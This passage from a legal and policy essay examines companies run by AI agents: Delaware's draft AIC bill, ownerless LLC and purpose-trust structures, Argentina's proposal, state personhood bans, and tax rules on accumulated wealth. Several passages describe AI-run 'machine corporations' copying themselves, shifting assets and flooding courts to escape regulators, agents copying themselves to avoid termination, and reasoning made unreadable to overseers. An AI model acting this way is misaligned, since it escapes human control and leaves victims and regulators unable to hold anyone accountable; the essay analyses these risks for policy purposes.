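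| Salib and Goldstein | Their argument does not need one | The AI system, for its own goals | Their argument leaves this open, but courts must be able to take its property |
| Brensing | Yes, through a holding company | Half goes to research and advocacy; half stays in the operating company | The holding company |
| Alexander and Simon, on companies | They take no position | They take no position | The state, by dissolving it |

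## Draft laws and bans on AI-run companies, 2022 to 2026

Delaware officials have drafted a law for something close to the A-corp, a company that an AI agent manages and somebody else owns. Argentina's president has proposed companies that need no human owners. Several American states have banned legal personhood for AI, but these bans hardly affect companies run by software.

### How the Delaware draft came about

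The plan began with a resolution that gave Delaware's AI Commission until January 2026 to draft legislation, according to Delaware News, the state government's news service. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's corporate rules. She then asked whether the state should allow it, Government Technology reports.

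In June 2026, a committee that had studied the question for a year proposed a bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). The bill would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, and a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial whose participants can ask for exemptions from particular state rules. According to Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, the bill's principal drafter is John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington.

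On November 19, the bill was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). A state representative on the sandbox subcommittee has said legislators will not consider it until 2027. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the bill has cleared a legislative subcommittee, which probably refers to the sandbox subcommittee's approval of the draft rather than a vote on an introduced bill. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

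### A company that must always have a member

Under the draft, an AI agent manages the AIC's business, and the AIC's only member chooses the agent. The member may be a human or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must designate another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

Three provisions block Bayern's zero-member LLC. Section 81-401 allows an AIC only one member, and section 81-601 dissolves an AIC that has none. Bayern would use the operating agreement to remove the 90-day rule in the uniform LLC act, but section 81-205 prevents an AIC's operating agreement from changing this ground for dissolution.

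The draft does not allow the 90 days. Membership ends automatically when a human member dies or becomes incapacitated, when any member goes bankrupt, or when a member entity dissolves. If the sole owner of an AIC died, the company would dissolve that day and could then only wind up its affairs. The draft includes no procedure for reviving it. This is harsher than ordinary LLC law, which gives a dead owner's family time to find a replacement.

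Bayern's other method, cross-ownership, fails in its simplest form, in which two AICs own each other, because section 81-201 bars one AIC from being the member of another.

These rules apply only to companies formed as AICs. A founder who wanted to avoid them could form an ordinary LLC and rely on Bayern's argument as before. Like the DAO statutes, the draft gives a court some reason to think that ordinary LLCs do not already allow what Bayern claims they do. But the drafters' allies do not concede the point. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) repeats the 2023 *Science* paper's claim that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company. Nay also co-wrote the *Science* paper, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The claim is in some tension with her earlier remark about human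 touches, although starting a company and operating one are different acts.

### Owners behind the member

The draft regulates who may be the member but not who must own that member. Since the member can be a Delaware LLC, a founder can use an LLC that itself has no human owner.

| Arrangement | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| An AIC has no member | It dissolves |
| Two AICs own each other | Forbidden |
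| A Delaware LLC with no members owns the AIC | Doubtful, because Delaware's LLC law would probably dissolve the owner, which would end its membership |
| A purpose trust owns a Delaware LLC, which owns the AIC | No rule against it |
| A memberless company from another state owns a Delaware LLC, which owns the AIC | No rule against it, if the other state permits the company at the top |
| An AIC and a Delaware LLC own each other | No rule against it, if owning the LLC fits the AIC's stated purpose |

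The purpose trust is the most secure of these arrangements. The trust cannot itself be the AIC's member, because the "statutory trust" on the draft's list is a business entity formed by a filing with the state, not a trust for a noncharitable purpose. But its trustee can hold an LLC, as Delaware law already seems to allow, and that LLC can be the member. The AIC would then always have exactly one member, and no human would have a beneficial claim to its property.

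In the last arrangement in the table, a founder owns a Delaware LLC, which forms an AIC and becomes its member. The founder then transfers the LLC to the AIC and leaves. The two companies now own each other, but only one is an AIC, so section 81-201 does not apply. The AIC still has the same member, so the founder would not need to amend the public certificate that names that member. Nothing in the draft would automatically alert the state to the transfer.

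The loop has a serious weakness because an AIC's member must add money whenever the AIC's capital falls too low, but a member that belongs to the same AIC has no outside source of funds. One large loss could leave both companies short, and a creditor could then ask a court to dissolve the AIC.

The member LLC could also follow a program's instructions, if Bayern is right about operating agreements. One program would then manage the AIC, and the same program or another would direct the member that is supposed to choose and replace the managing program. The draft gives the member duties of loyalty and care toward the AIC, but those duties offer little protection if the member has no independent judgment.

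During the trial, the committee that runs the sandbox could stop all of this. It may add its own conditions for applicants and can turn one down without any right of appeal, so it could ask which humans own the member and reject the company if there were none. Patibanda-Sanchez told a commission meeting that the state wants to move the AIC from the sandbox into its permanent law if the tests go well. If legislators did that without replacing the committee's screening, the text would let an ownerless entity hold an AIC indefinitely.

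### What the human representative adds

The draft provides for one human in the structure, a "member representative" whom the member designates to act on its behalf. The Delaware General Assembly text defines an individual as "a living human being", so a program cannot be the representative. The AIC and its member must give the representative's name, address, email and telephone number to the registered agent, who forwards lawsuits to both the AIC and the representative. The agent must have an office in Delaware with a person in it and serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs.

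This fixes a problem with Bayern's storage broker, which had to recognize a genuine lawsuit by itself. The representative also consents to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts, so a judge could order a known person to appear and explain what the company was doing.

The representative has much less responsibility than a Swiss or British director. The draft gives the representative no duties beyond those that come from acting for the member, and no liability for the AIC's debts. The representative need not own anything or have access to the program, and is not named on the certificate of formation, which names only the member. The AIC does not dissolve if the post falls vacant, though the company and its member must notify the registered agent of a change within five days. An ownerless member could pay an employee or a professional to do the job. That person would be a contact for courts and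 creditors, but would have no claim to the wealth and no evident power to redirect it against the member's wishes.

### Capital, profits and purpose

The drafters worried much more about AICs with too little money than about AICs with too much. The member must start the company with enough cash, or securities quickly convertible to cash, to make it "adequately capitalized". To meet that standard, the company must be able to stay in business, pay its debts on time, and have enough capital for the business it does. Its assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or its equivalent. A creditor can enforce the member's obligation to contribute.

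Section 81-407 forbids a distribution that would leave the company below this standard. Suppose the minimum is $500,000 and an AIC has $3 million in assets, including $700,000 in cash, and $2 million in debts. The debt test alone would let it pay out almost $500,000. But it must also keep $500,000 in cash, so it can pay its member only $200,000.

The owner of an AIC must leave at least the minimum in the company. This partly answers the objection that an A-corp's human owner could take out all the wealth meant to give the AI system a reason to obey the law. Whether the prospect of losing that sum would affect the AI system's behavior depends on how high the Secretary sets it.

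The draft sets no upper limit. Either the AI agent or the member may decide to make a distribution, but neither has to. An AIC has perpetual duration and may pursue "any lawful purpose" except banking, whether or not it seeks a profit. A company whose stated purpose was to maintain and improve its own software would apparently qualify, and it could keep everything it earned. Charity law would not require it to pay money out unless it became a charity.

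An ordinary human member would usually take some of the profit, or dissolve the company and collect what remained. But both powers appear to be defaults that the operating agreement can remove, since section 81-205 does not protect either one. If the agreement removed them and was hard to amend, even a human owner might have to wait until a court or some other event ended the company. The member would then receive whatever remained after the company paid its debts. If a purpose trust owned the member, the money would pass to the trust.

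The limits on distributions also do not cover some transfers, because the draft defines a distribution as a transfer to the member. If an AIC invested $2 million in a new LLC of its own, that would not be a distribution, so section 81-407 would not forbid it. A creditor or an official would have grounds to act if the investment left the AIC short of cash.

### A trial with an end date

Under the act's current time limits, a company could make little use of its perpetual duration and could not compound wealth for a century. The company form would be available only inside the sandbox, which would close 30 months after the state put the law into effect. Each participant would have 24 months to complete its test, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

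The sandbox is also narrower than the AIC provisions suggest. The member must be a Delaware entity, because the sandbox chapter bars individuals from applying. The AIC may test its business only with "counterparties", which the chapter defines to exclude individuals too. Read literally, this would keep Bayern's vending machines out of the trial, because their customers are people. An AI agent that sold cloud storage to companies would fit much better.

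Officials would have unusually strong powers to end a test. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC for reasons such as inadequate capital or unlawful activity. The Secretary, who administers the sandbox, could also order an AIC to dissolve without first going to court if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the law or harming the state's interests. The participant could appeal only to the sandbox committee, which the Secretary chairs.

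Applicants must swear that they are technically able to terminate their AI agent when the test ends. This might not be true if the agent has copied itself elsewhere.

### The case for the AIC, and the complaints

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that companies will use autonomous agents whatever Delaware does, so the state should give those agents a legal identity that victims can sue. They warn that the activity will otherwise move offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, pointed out that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms.

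The argument for experimenting is stronger than the argument about accountability. People harmed by an agent can already sue the company that uses it, as they could sue Andon Labs over something Luna did. The AIC would replace that defendant with a separate company whose owner is mostly protected from liability. Zeberkiewicz described this liability shield as the incentive to take part. An AIC would therefore help victims only if the alternative were an anonymous or memberless operator, and such an operator is unlikely to apply.

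The member is not liable for the AIC's acts merely because it owns and uses the company, provided the AIC has adequate capital. The member loses this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or let the AIC do business that the member should have known was outside the stated purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called this liability shield too generous and its justification underdeveloped, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

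The second exception covers more than deliberate violations, because the draft counts a violation as willful if the person should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The member must still have used the AIC for the violation, so an owner who set a sensible goal and knew nothing of the agent's methods would probably be protected. The member LLC's own limited liability would also protect its owners, though applicants must prove that the member itself has adequate capital.

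Other critics have objected to who wrote the proposal and who would supervise it. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes that the public case for the plan came from the Secretary of State, who would run the sandbox, and Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which is building it. Norm Ai also leads the public-private partnership developing the rules for industry. The Secretary of State would chair the committee, set the minimum capital and appoint two of the ten voting members. The Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would also have votes, which is some protection. But the Chief Justice's seat is also a problem, because disputes over AICs would begin in the Court of Chancery and could reach the Supreme Court on appeal.

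Delaware also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told commissioners that a new kind of entity would be "a huge benefit" to it. Each AIC would owe $1,000 a year. A few hundred test companies would add little to the state's revenue, so its incentive is the prospect of a permanent law.

Quinn concentrates on transparency. The draft exempts records that participants give to the sandbox's officials from Delaware's freedom of information law and requires committee members to keep them confidential. Interim reports on the tests are optional. The committee must publish a final report within six months of the last test, but if tests ran until the sandbox closed, the act could expire before the report was due. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise legislators a full record on which to base a permanent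 law, but in that case legislators might have to decide whether to extend the act without the final report, the most important part of that record.

Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on October 26, 2026. He asked for documents about the AIC, including safety assessments and details of the industry's involvement. Comer argued that the plan would help owners escape liability for reckless acts by their AI agents. According to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), he also feared that the plan might serve companies trying to capture regulators and keep out competitors. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the request.

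It is unclear whether any large company asked for the bill. In April the billionaire Mark Cuban had posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency pegged to an ordinary one. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative. The exchange is evidence of enthusiasm, but the resolution behind the sandbox predates it.

Comer's most important point may be his warning that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. A federal law would override the competition among states that worried LoPucki, but a law that only banned AICs would leave ordinary LLCs unchanged.

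### Argentina's non-human corporations

President Javier Milei of Argentina described a more radical plan in the *Financial Times* in June 2026. The blogger Nick Stevens quotes him as proposing "non-human corporations" run entirely by AI agents, in which human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". Milei planned to combine the new form with unregulated AI and a low corporate tax rate, and he hoped to make Buenos Aires what Amsterdam had been in the age of sail.

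Milei's proposal would expressly authorize what Bayern had to infer from gaps in LLC statutes. It would make having an owner optional, whereas Delaware's drafters required one. A country could drop human shareholders and still require a human promoter to sign the formation papers or a human representative to answer to its courts. Those people would make the company easier to find and sue, but neither role would give them a reason to demand its profits. An ordinary Argentine company directed by software would presumably remain subject to existing company law, since Milei's proposal concerned a new category of company.

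Foreign founders might find the form useful. The Delaware draft does not stop an Argentine corporation from owning the Delaware LLC that owns an AIC. If one did, American courts would have to decide whether the internal affairs doctrine covers the Argentine rule that allows the Argentine corporation to have no human owners.

Milei's idea alarmed the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warned that non-human corporations could end up ruling the people of a country that recognized them. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) replied that corporations already behave like non-human intelligences, because they pursue profit regardless of the damage to human life. This is partly true, but it leaves out where the profit goes. Shareholders in an oil company want dividends, which return money to people who spend it, pay tax on it and eventually die, whereas a corporation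 that needed no shareholders could keep its profit.

Stevens imagined that most readers would find the plan dystopian, and he didn't think they would be wrong. In December, Markovic still described it only as Milei's proposal.

### State bans on AI personhood

In 2022, before most of these proposals existed, Idaho passed a law prohibiting personhood for AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids its government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI, land, plants, bodies of water and many other things. These lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns to give legal rights to rivers and animals as about business.

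Neither law clearly applies to an ordinary company directed by software. In Bayern's arrangement, the LLC is the legal person, and the program has no rights or property. If a Utah court let such an LLC enforce a lease, it would be recognizing the company, as courts routinely do. Markovic counts at least four states that ban AI personhood and reaches the same conclusion about their bans.

A challenger might argue that the LLC was a disguise, and that recognizing it would give the program personhood in substance. This argument has some appeal because Bayern himself called his technique a close surrogate for personhood. But it would also count against companies that follow a price index or an automated trading system, which courts recognize, and it would be difficult to say how much influence a program needed before the company became a disguise.

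Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems incapable of personhood and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager. The ban on AI managers would rule out forming a Delaware-style AIC in Ohio, because an AI agent manages an AIC.

An ordinary LLC might still fall outside the law, because Bayern's program holds no formal office. Given the law's purpose, an Ohio judge could reasonably decide that the program was in effect a manager. The result would depend on the final wording and on whether the company was formed in Ohio, as Aineko LLC was, according to ClawBank by its agent. An LLC from a more permissive state could argue that its choice of manager was an internal affair for that state to regulate.

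These bans determine whether an AI system can be a person. Brakel (2026) treats Milei's corporations and the AI rights movement as one question of personhood in *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Both would give AI systems more power, but a legislature could reject every claim the movement makes and still leave a program in charge of a company.

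### Machine corporations that copy themselves

In December 2026 Erik Hoel, of Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a rule aimed at companies run by AI. According to Markovic's account of their paper, they call such a company a "machine corporation", or M-corp, and argue that it would have the rights of an ordinary company but escape much of the accountability, because software can copy itself and cannot be imprisoned.

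In their main scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already allows DAOs to register as companies, and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group files many court challenges at once, moves whatever assets it can to related companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack in computer security, in which one person runs many false identities, though here each identity would be a real company with a right to sue.

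Hoel and Aguirre also argue that an M-corp could be harder to deter than a company run by humans. Suppose that breaking a rule would earn a company $1 million but carry a 30 percent chance of a $2 million fine. The expected fine is $600,000, so an M-corp run only for profit would break the rule. The managers of a human-run competitor would also have to consider the chance that one of them would go to prison, and might well decide against it.

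That advantage is real but smaller than it first appears, because human managers also break rules when the fines are low enough, especially if prosecutors would struggle to show which manager was responsible. A higher fine would also change the M-corp's calculation, provided it had the money to pay and could not hide it. The copying scenario matters because it undermines that condition.

The Delaware draft would make mass copying difficult within the state. Every AIC would need a separate application, its own capital and the committee's approval, and one AIC could not own another. But the draft does not prevent an AIC from forming ordinary LLCs without permission, if that fits its stated purpose. The scenario therefore works better with ordinary companies than with companies that officially belong to an AI agent.

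Intent would also be hard to prove. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended, but the evidence of an M-corp's intentions might be spread across millions or even billions of documents in its reasoning logs. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. Delaware's draft law would partly address this by presuming that an AI agent intended its actions and any consequences that a sensible person could have foreseen. It would also presume that the agent and its company knew whatever the agent could derive from its training. These presumptions would spare plaintiffs much of the search through the logs, but would apply only to AICs.

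Since January 1, 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used AI cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers an ordinary company directed by software, because the company uses the program. It might also cover a founder who wrote the program and then left. The law does not require the company to have an owner, a human in control or enough money to pay a claim.

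Hoel and Aguirre would go further. Their main proposal would bar any company from forming or doing business in a jurisdiction unless a known person really controlled it and answered for its conduct. They would also create a national registry that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor, ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability. Tighter international standards against money laundering could cut M-corps off from banks.

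Their central rule applies to every company that operates in the jurisdiction, so it would cover Bayern's LLC wherever its founder had formed it. It would also cover the trust-owned LLC and the AIC, unless a human could overrule the program. Delaware's draft has nearly the opposite emphasis, since it requires an owner but allows that owner to be a company that no human directs.

A professional trustee with full power to stop the program but no claim to the company's profits would satisfy Hoel and Aguirre's rule. The rule would end software's exclusive control over such wealth, but the wealth could keep growing without an owner.

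The two researchers leave open how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another. A country could refuse to let a foreign M-corp open a bank account or sign a lease there, but it would have more trouble restricting one that sold services online and kept its money in cryptocurrency.

They also have no solution yet for people who take money to act as the accountable human. The rule would probably have to test what that person could actually do, such as dismiss the AI agent, freeze the accounts and shut down the servers. Even a person with all those powers might never use them if the company paid well and the program usually seemed competent.

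## Whether any rule would force the money out

A person with full power to stop a program may still have no reason to pay out the money it controls. Federal law pushes some kinds of funds to spend, and it taxes almost everything that earns income. But most of the rules that might shrink an ownerless fortune apply only to charities or to companies with shareholders, so a founder can avoid them by choosing a legal form that is neither.

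### The payout rule

Congress created the payout rule in 1969 as one of several excise taxes on private foundations. Section 4942 of the Internal Revenue Code imposes a 30 percent penalty tax on "the undistributed income of a private foundation" (U.S. Code, *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, 2015). A foundation has until the end of the following year to spend the amount required for a given year. If it pays the 30 percent and still keeps the money, a second tax takes an amount equal to the whole shortfall.

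The name "undistributed income" is misleading, because the amount a foundation must distribute depends on its assets. The U.S. Code sets that amount at 5 percent of the market value of the foundation's assets, excluding those used directly in its charitable work, minus certain taxes. A foundation that ran a free public archive would not count the archive's servers. The IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* adds that a foundation may set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects. Reasonable spending on the foundation's own charitable work also counts toward the requirement, so a program running a foundation could meet part of it by paying for the computing that the work needed.

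All of this applies only to private foundations. Section 509 defines a private foundation as an "organization described in section 501(c)(3)", the provision that exempts charities from income tax, unless it is a church, school, hospital or other public charity. Under section 508, a new organization generally does not count as a 501(c)(3) organization until it applies to the IRS. A zero-member LLC that never applies is therefore not a private foundation, however rich it becomes and even if it gives some of its money away.

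Those definitions alone would have let charitable trusts easily avoid the foundation rules. A donor could have claimed a tax deduction for a gift to a trust whose trustees then never applied for exemption. Section 4947 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Application of taxes to certain nonexempt trusts*, prevents this. It applies the foundation rules to a trust without an exemption if "all of the unexpired interests" in it serve charitable purposes and it is one "for which a deduction was allowed". The deduction can be from income, estate or gift tax. The ACTEC Foundation's *The Accidental Private Foundation*, a guide from a trust lawyers' charity, points out that a donor can claim the deduction even if the IRS has never recognized the trust as a charity.

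A noncharitable purpose trust meets neither condition. Its purpose is by definition not charitable, and nobody should have received a deduction for funding it.

Adding a charity to the trust's terms would probably not change the result. The second part of section 4947 covers trusts that are only partly charitable and hold money for which someone took a deduction. It subjects them to the foundation rules on self-dealing, business holdings, risky investments and improper spending, but not to the payout rule in section 4942. A trust for software might not fall under even this part. *Protecting Pets* (Skarbnik 2015) describes an IRS ruling on a trust that was to pay for a pet's care and then give the remainder to charity. The IRS refused the estate a charitable deduction because a pet is not a person who can be a beneficiary. If the IRS took the same view of a program, a trust that maintained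 the program first and helped a charity later would have no deduction and would stay outside both parts of section 4947.

### What would bring a vehicle inside the rule

An LLC would come under the payout rule if it applied for charitable exemption, received it and did not qualify as a public charity. A company without members might have trouble getting the exemption. Since 2021 the IRS has generally required an applicant LLC's governing documents to limit membership to charities and government bodies. A company with no members has no member who breaks that rule, but an official could reasonably decide that the IRS wanted a charity in charge.

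A purpose trust would come under the rule if it became wholly charitable and somebody took a deduction. A single deduction by the trust itself, for a charitable gift it made from its income, would meet the second condition.

The AICPA (2024), the professional body for American accountants, has asked the IRS to clarify that section 4947 also covers wholly charitable foundations and nonstock corporations (corporations without shareholders) that lack tax exemption. This would close a gap for charities that are not trusts, but it would do little about an ownerless LLC, because the AICPA would keep the condition that somebody has taken a deduction.

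A private foundation that owned a business would face a second and possibly more demanding rule. Section 4943 generally stops a foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20 percent of a business. An exception added in 2018 covers a business that a foundation owns completely, but the business must give the foundation its net operating income every year, minus taxes and a reasonable reserve. That would make it much harder for a program to build up its company than a 5 percent payout would.

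### The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, and Priscilla Chan chose to stay outside these rules when they set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative as an LLC in December 2015. They promised it 99 percent of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, over their lifetimes. Zuckerberg explained that they would get no tax benefit from transferring shares to an LLC but would gain flexibility. The LLC could make grants, invest in companies and take part in policy debates. The couple also have a private foundation, which must follow the payout rule for the money it holds.

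Zuckerberg and Chan's LLC is good evidence that a very large fortune can serve public purposes without a legal duty to spend 5 percent a year. It is weaker evidence about ownerless wealth, because they control the LLC and could change their minds. They pay capital gains tax when it sells shares, and they have made a public promise that people can hold them to. When they die, whatever they still own will pass to somebody or be subject to estate tax. If the founders of a similar LLC left it to a program and gave up their membership, it would still have no payout duty, and these pressures would be gone.

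### Surplus money in a purpose trust

Section 409(3) of the *Uniform Trust Code* is the closest thing to a payout rule for purpose trusts. The trustee may use the property only for the trust's purpose, but if a court determines that the property is worth more than the purpose requires, the surplus goes to the settlor. If the settlor is dead, it goes to the settlor's successors, usually the people named in the will or the heirs.

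Judges have used similar powers over pet trusts. Leona Helmsley, a New York hotel owner, left $12 million in trust for her dog, and a court cut it to $2 million. In a 2014 case that Skarbnik describes, a man left most of a $4.5 million estate, including his house, in trust for his pets and directed their caretaker to live there with them. His executor wanted to sell the house, move the caretaker somewhere cheaper and give the difference to charity. The judge refused because the executor's plan would have changed the owner's arrangements, whereas Helmsley had left more money than her arrangements required.

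The distinction matters for software. If a founder left a large sum "to keep this program running", a judge would be likely to compare the fund with the hosting bill. If the founder had specified a data centre, regular upgrades and a staff of engineers, a judge who followed the 2014 case would hesitate to substitute cheaper arrangements. A purpose such as improving the program indefinitely could use up any amount of money.

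The trust's terms can also decide where a surplus goes. The settlor or the settlor's successors receive it only by default, and the drafters' comment confirms that "[t]he disposition of excess funds is within the settlor's control." A founder could name a second purpose trust with the same purpose, or an LLC that follows the same program. A court that found a surplus would then move the money from one ownerless vehicle to another. In Kansas, the committee that adapted the code changed "must be distributed" to "may be distributed", which weakens the default claim of the settlor's family.

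It is less clear whether the terms can stop a court from finding a surplus at all. Section 105 of the code lists the rules that a settlor cannot override, and section 409 is not among them, so on a literal reading a settlor could write that no amount is excessive. But a settlor cannot override a court's power to modify or end a trust under sections 410 to 416, for example when something happens that the settlor did not anticipate, or its power to act "in the interests of justice". A judge who thought the fund absurdly large could use these powers to release money, though the settlor could make this harder by writing that rapid growth was expected and welcome.

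The power is even less useful against a trust-owned LLC. The trust's only property is the membership interest, and if its purpose is to hold that interest, it needs all of it. Even if the company had $1 billion in the bank, the trust would not obviously have a surplus. This is an inference from the code's wording, since the examples in the drafters' comments are pets, graves and small gifts to good causes.

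Even where section 409(3) applies, it allows a court to release money if somebody asks but does not require yearly distributions. The old rule against accumulations was stricter, but a founder can choose a state that has abolished it.

### How the IRS would classify an LLC with no members

Income tax takes money from a fund whether or not anyone wants it paid out. The amount depends on what kind of taxpayer the fund is, and the regulations classify LLCs by their number of owners. The eCFR's *Classification of certain business entities*, the government's online text of the main regulation, treats an American LLC as a partnership by default "if it has two or more members". If the LLC has a single owner, the IRS by default disregards it, and the owner reports its income as their own. Either kind may elect to pay tax as a corporation instead.

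Neither the regulation nor the companion rule in Tax Notes' *Business entities; definitions* has a category for an LLC with no owner. The companion rule covers entities with "two or more members" and those with "only one owner". The IRS does not appear to have published a ruling on such LLCs, so any answer is an inference.

The founder can avoid most of the difficulty by electing corporate tax status before leaving. The regulation calls an unincorporated business that is taxed as a corporation an "association", and its status as one is "not affected by any change in the number of members". The rule's examples all involve companies that still have an owner, and the drafters were probably not thinking of a fall from one member to none, but the wording covers it. The LLC would go on paying the 21 percent corporate rate.

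If the founder made no election, the IRS would have treated the LLC's income as the founder's own, but the founder is no longer a member. The IRS might argue that the founder never really left, especially if he or she still had some influence over the program, and keep taxing him or her on that income. Otherwise, the most sensible answer is that the LLC becomes a corporation for tax purposes, since it has income that no one else's return could include. The AICPA's recommendations offer some support, because they would classify nonstock corporations that work like purpose trusts as corporations, even though these have no shareholders either.

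An older decision suggests otherwise. Tax Notes' *Tax Court Finds Trust That Lacks 'Associates' May Not Be Classified* reports a ruling that a family trust could not be an association because it had no "associates", meaning people who had joined together in business. A company without members has none either. But the court applied earlier regulations, and the current ones let an LLC with a single owner be an association, so joining together no longer seems to be required.

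The program could not easily correct this later. The election form must be signed by every member or by an authorized "officer, manager, or member", and an officer or manager who signs must confirm under penalty of perjury that they are authorized. A company with no members would have to appoint a human officer to sign. If the election covered any time before the founder left, the founder would have to sign too.

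If A and B are each other's only member and neither elects to be taxed as a corporation, the IRS would treat each as part of the other, leaving no taxpayer to owe tax on their income. A court would almost certainly reject that result and would probably treat at least one of them as a corporation.

A trust-owned LLC raises none of these problems. It has one owner, so its income goes on the trust's tax return unless the LLC elects to be a corporation.

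### Two taxes on hoarded profits

Shareholders pay tax on dividends, which gives the owners of a private company a reason to leave profits inside it. Congress discourages this with two 20 percent penalty taxes, each charged on top of the ordinary corporate tax.

The accumulated earnings tax, in sections 531 to 537, applies to a corporation formed or used "for the purpose of avoiding the income tax with respect to its shareholders". It falls on profits kept beyond the reasonable needs of the business, though most companies can accumulate at least $250,000 without justifying it. A memberless LLC taxed as a corporation could keep far more than its business needed, but it has no shareholders whose tax it could be avoiding.

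The government's one textual argument would be that, since 1984, section 532 has applied the tax "without regard to the number of shareholders", which includes zero. Congress added those words to cover companies with thousands of shareholders, after a court had held that the tax was meant for companies controlled by a few people. They do not remove the separate condition about purpose. Under section 533, unreasonable accumulation establishes that purpose unless the company proves otherwise, which a company with no shareholders should find easy to do.

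The personal holding company tax, in sections 541 to 547, applies regardless of motive to a company that gets at least 60 percent of its adjusted income from passive sources such as dividends, interest and rent, if more than half of its stock by value is "owned, directly or indirectly, by or for not more than 5 individuals". No individual owns any part of a memberless LLC, so it would not meet the ownership test. A company that does owe the tax can generally cancel it by paying a late dividend, but a memberless company has nobody to pay.

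If a purpose trust owns the company, the company would again seem to have no individual owners under the personal holding company tax. For that tax, stock held by a trust counts as belonging to the trust's beneficiaries, and a purpose trust has none. But the accumulated earnings tax could now apply, because the trust is a shareholder and would owe up to 23.8 percent on any dividends. If the LLC elected corporate status and never paid a dividend, the IRS could plausibly argue that the company was sparing the trust that tax. The company would answer that it needed the money for its business, and a business that runs on computing power can nearly always claim to need more computing power.

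The ownerless vehicle with the firmest legal basis is also the one most exposed to the accumulated earnings tax. Even so, if the company paid a dividend to avoid the tax, the dividend would go to the trustee, who could keep it for the trust's purpose, so the money would leave the company without reaching anyone who could spend it on themselves. A Delaware AIC would be in the same position if a purpose trust stood behind its member, since the draft law never requires a distribution.

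### How the IRS would tax a purpose trust

The AICPA told the Treasury in 2024 that the tax status of purpose trusts was uncertain. One reason is that the tax regulation, as quoted in The Tax Adviser, defines a trust as an arrangement in which trustees take title to property to protect or conserve it "for the beneficiaries", and a purpose trust has none. The AICPA wants the IRS to confirm that a purpose trust is generally an ordinary trust, and that it cannot deduct spending on its purpose unless that spending counts as a distribution to a beneficiary.

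This would extend the IRS's approach to pets. The IRS ruled in 1976 that a valid trust for an animal pays tax as a trust but gets no deduction for money spent on the animal. *Max's Taxes* (Beyer and Wilkerson, 2009) gives the example of a $1 million trust that earns $50,000 in a year and spends all of it on a dog, a horse and their caretaker. If the caretaker is the beneficiary, the trust deducts the $50,000 and owes nothing, and the caretaker pays tax on it. If the animals are the beneficiaries, the trust has no income left but still owes about $16,500 at the rates of the time.

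The missing deduction removes a tax incentive to distribute income. A trust now pays the top federal rate of 37 percent once its taxable income passes about $16,000, while a single person pays that rate only on income above roughly $640,000. Trustees of a family trust can therefore often save tax by distributing income to relatives in lower brackets. Beyer and Wilkerson point out that a pet trust has no such incentive, because its tax is the same whether it spends the income or keeps it. The same should be true of a trust to maintain a program, even though its tax would be heavier than a family trust's.

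A trust that ran a business could still deduct its ordinary business costs. The rule would therefore hurt a trust that paid to keep an AI companion online much more than one whose program sold cloud storage.

The AICPA would also let purpose trusts choose to pay tax as corporations. It defends this mainly on grounds of fairness, since founders can already choose their tax treatment through their choice of legal form. For a trust that kept its income, being taxed as a corporation would cut the top rate from 40.8 percent, which includes a 3.8 percent tax on investment income, to 21 percent.

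### A hundred million dollars after thirty years

Suppose that each kind of vehicle starts with $100 million and earns 7 percent a year, all of it taxable as ordinary income in the year it arises, and that tax rates stay at their 2026 levels. The foundation pays the 1.39 percent tax on net investment income under *Section 4940* of the Internal Revenue Code, and the others pay nothing except taxes.

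| Vehicle | Yearly growth | Value after 30 years | Given to charity | Paid in tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation, paying the legal minimum | 2.00% | $181 million | $199 million | $4 million |
| Private foundation, paying a full 5 percent plus the tax | 1.90% | $176 million | $200 million | $4 million |
| Purpose trust, taxed at 40.8 percent | 4.14% | $338 million | Nothing | $164 million |
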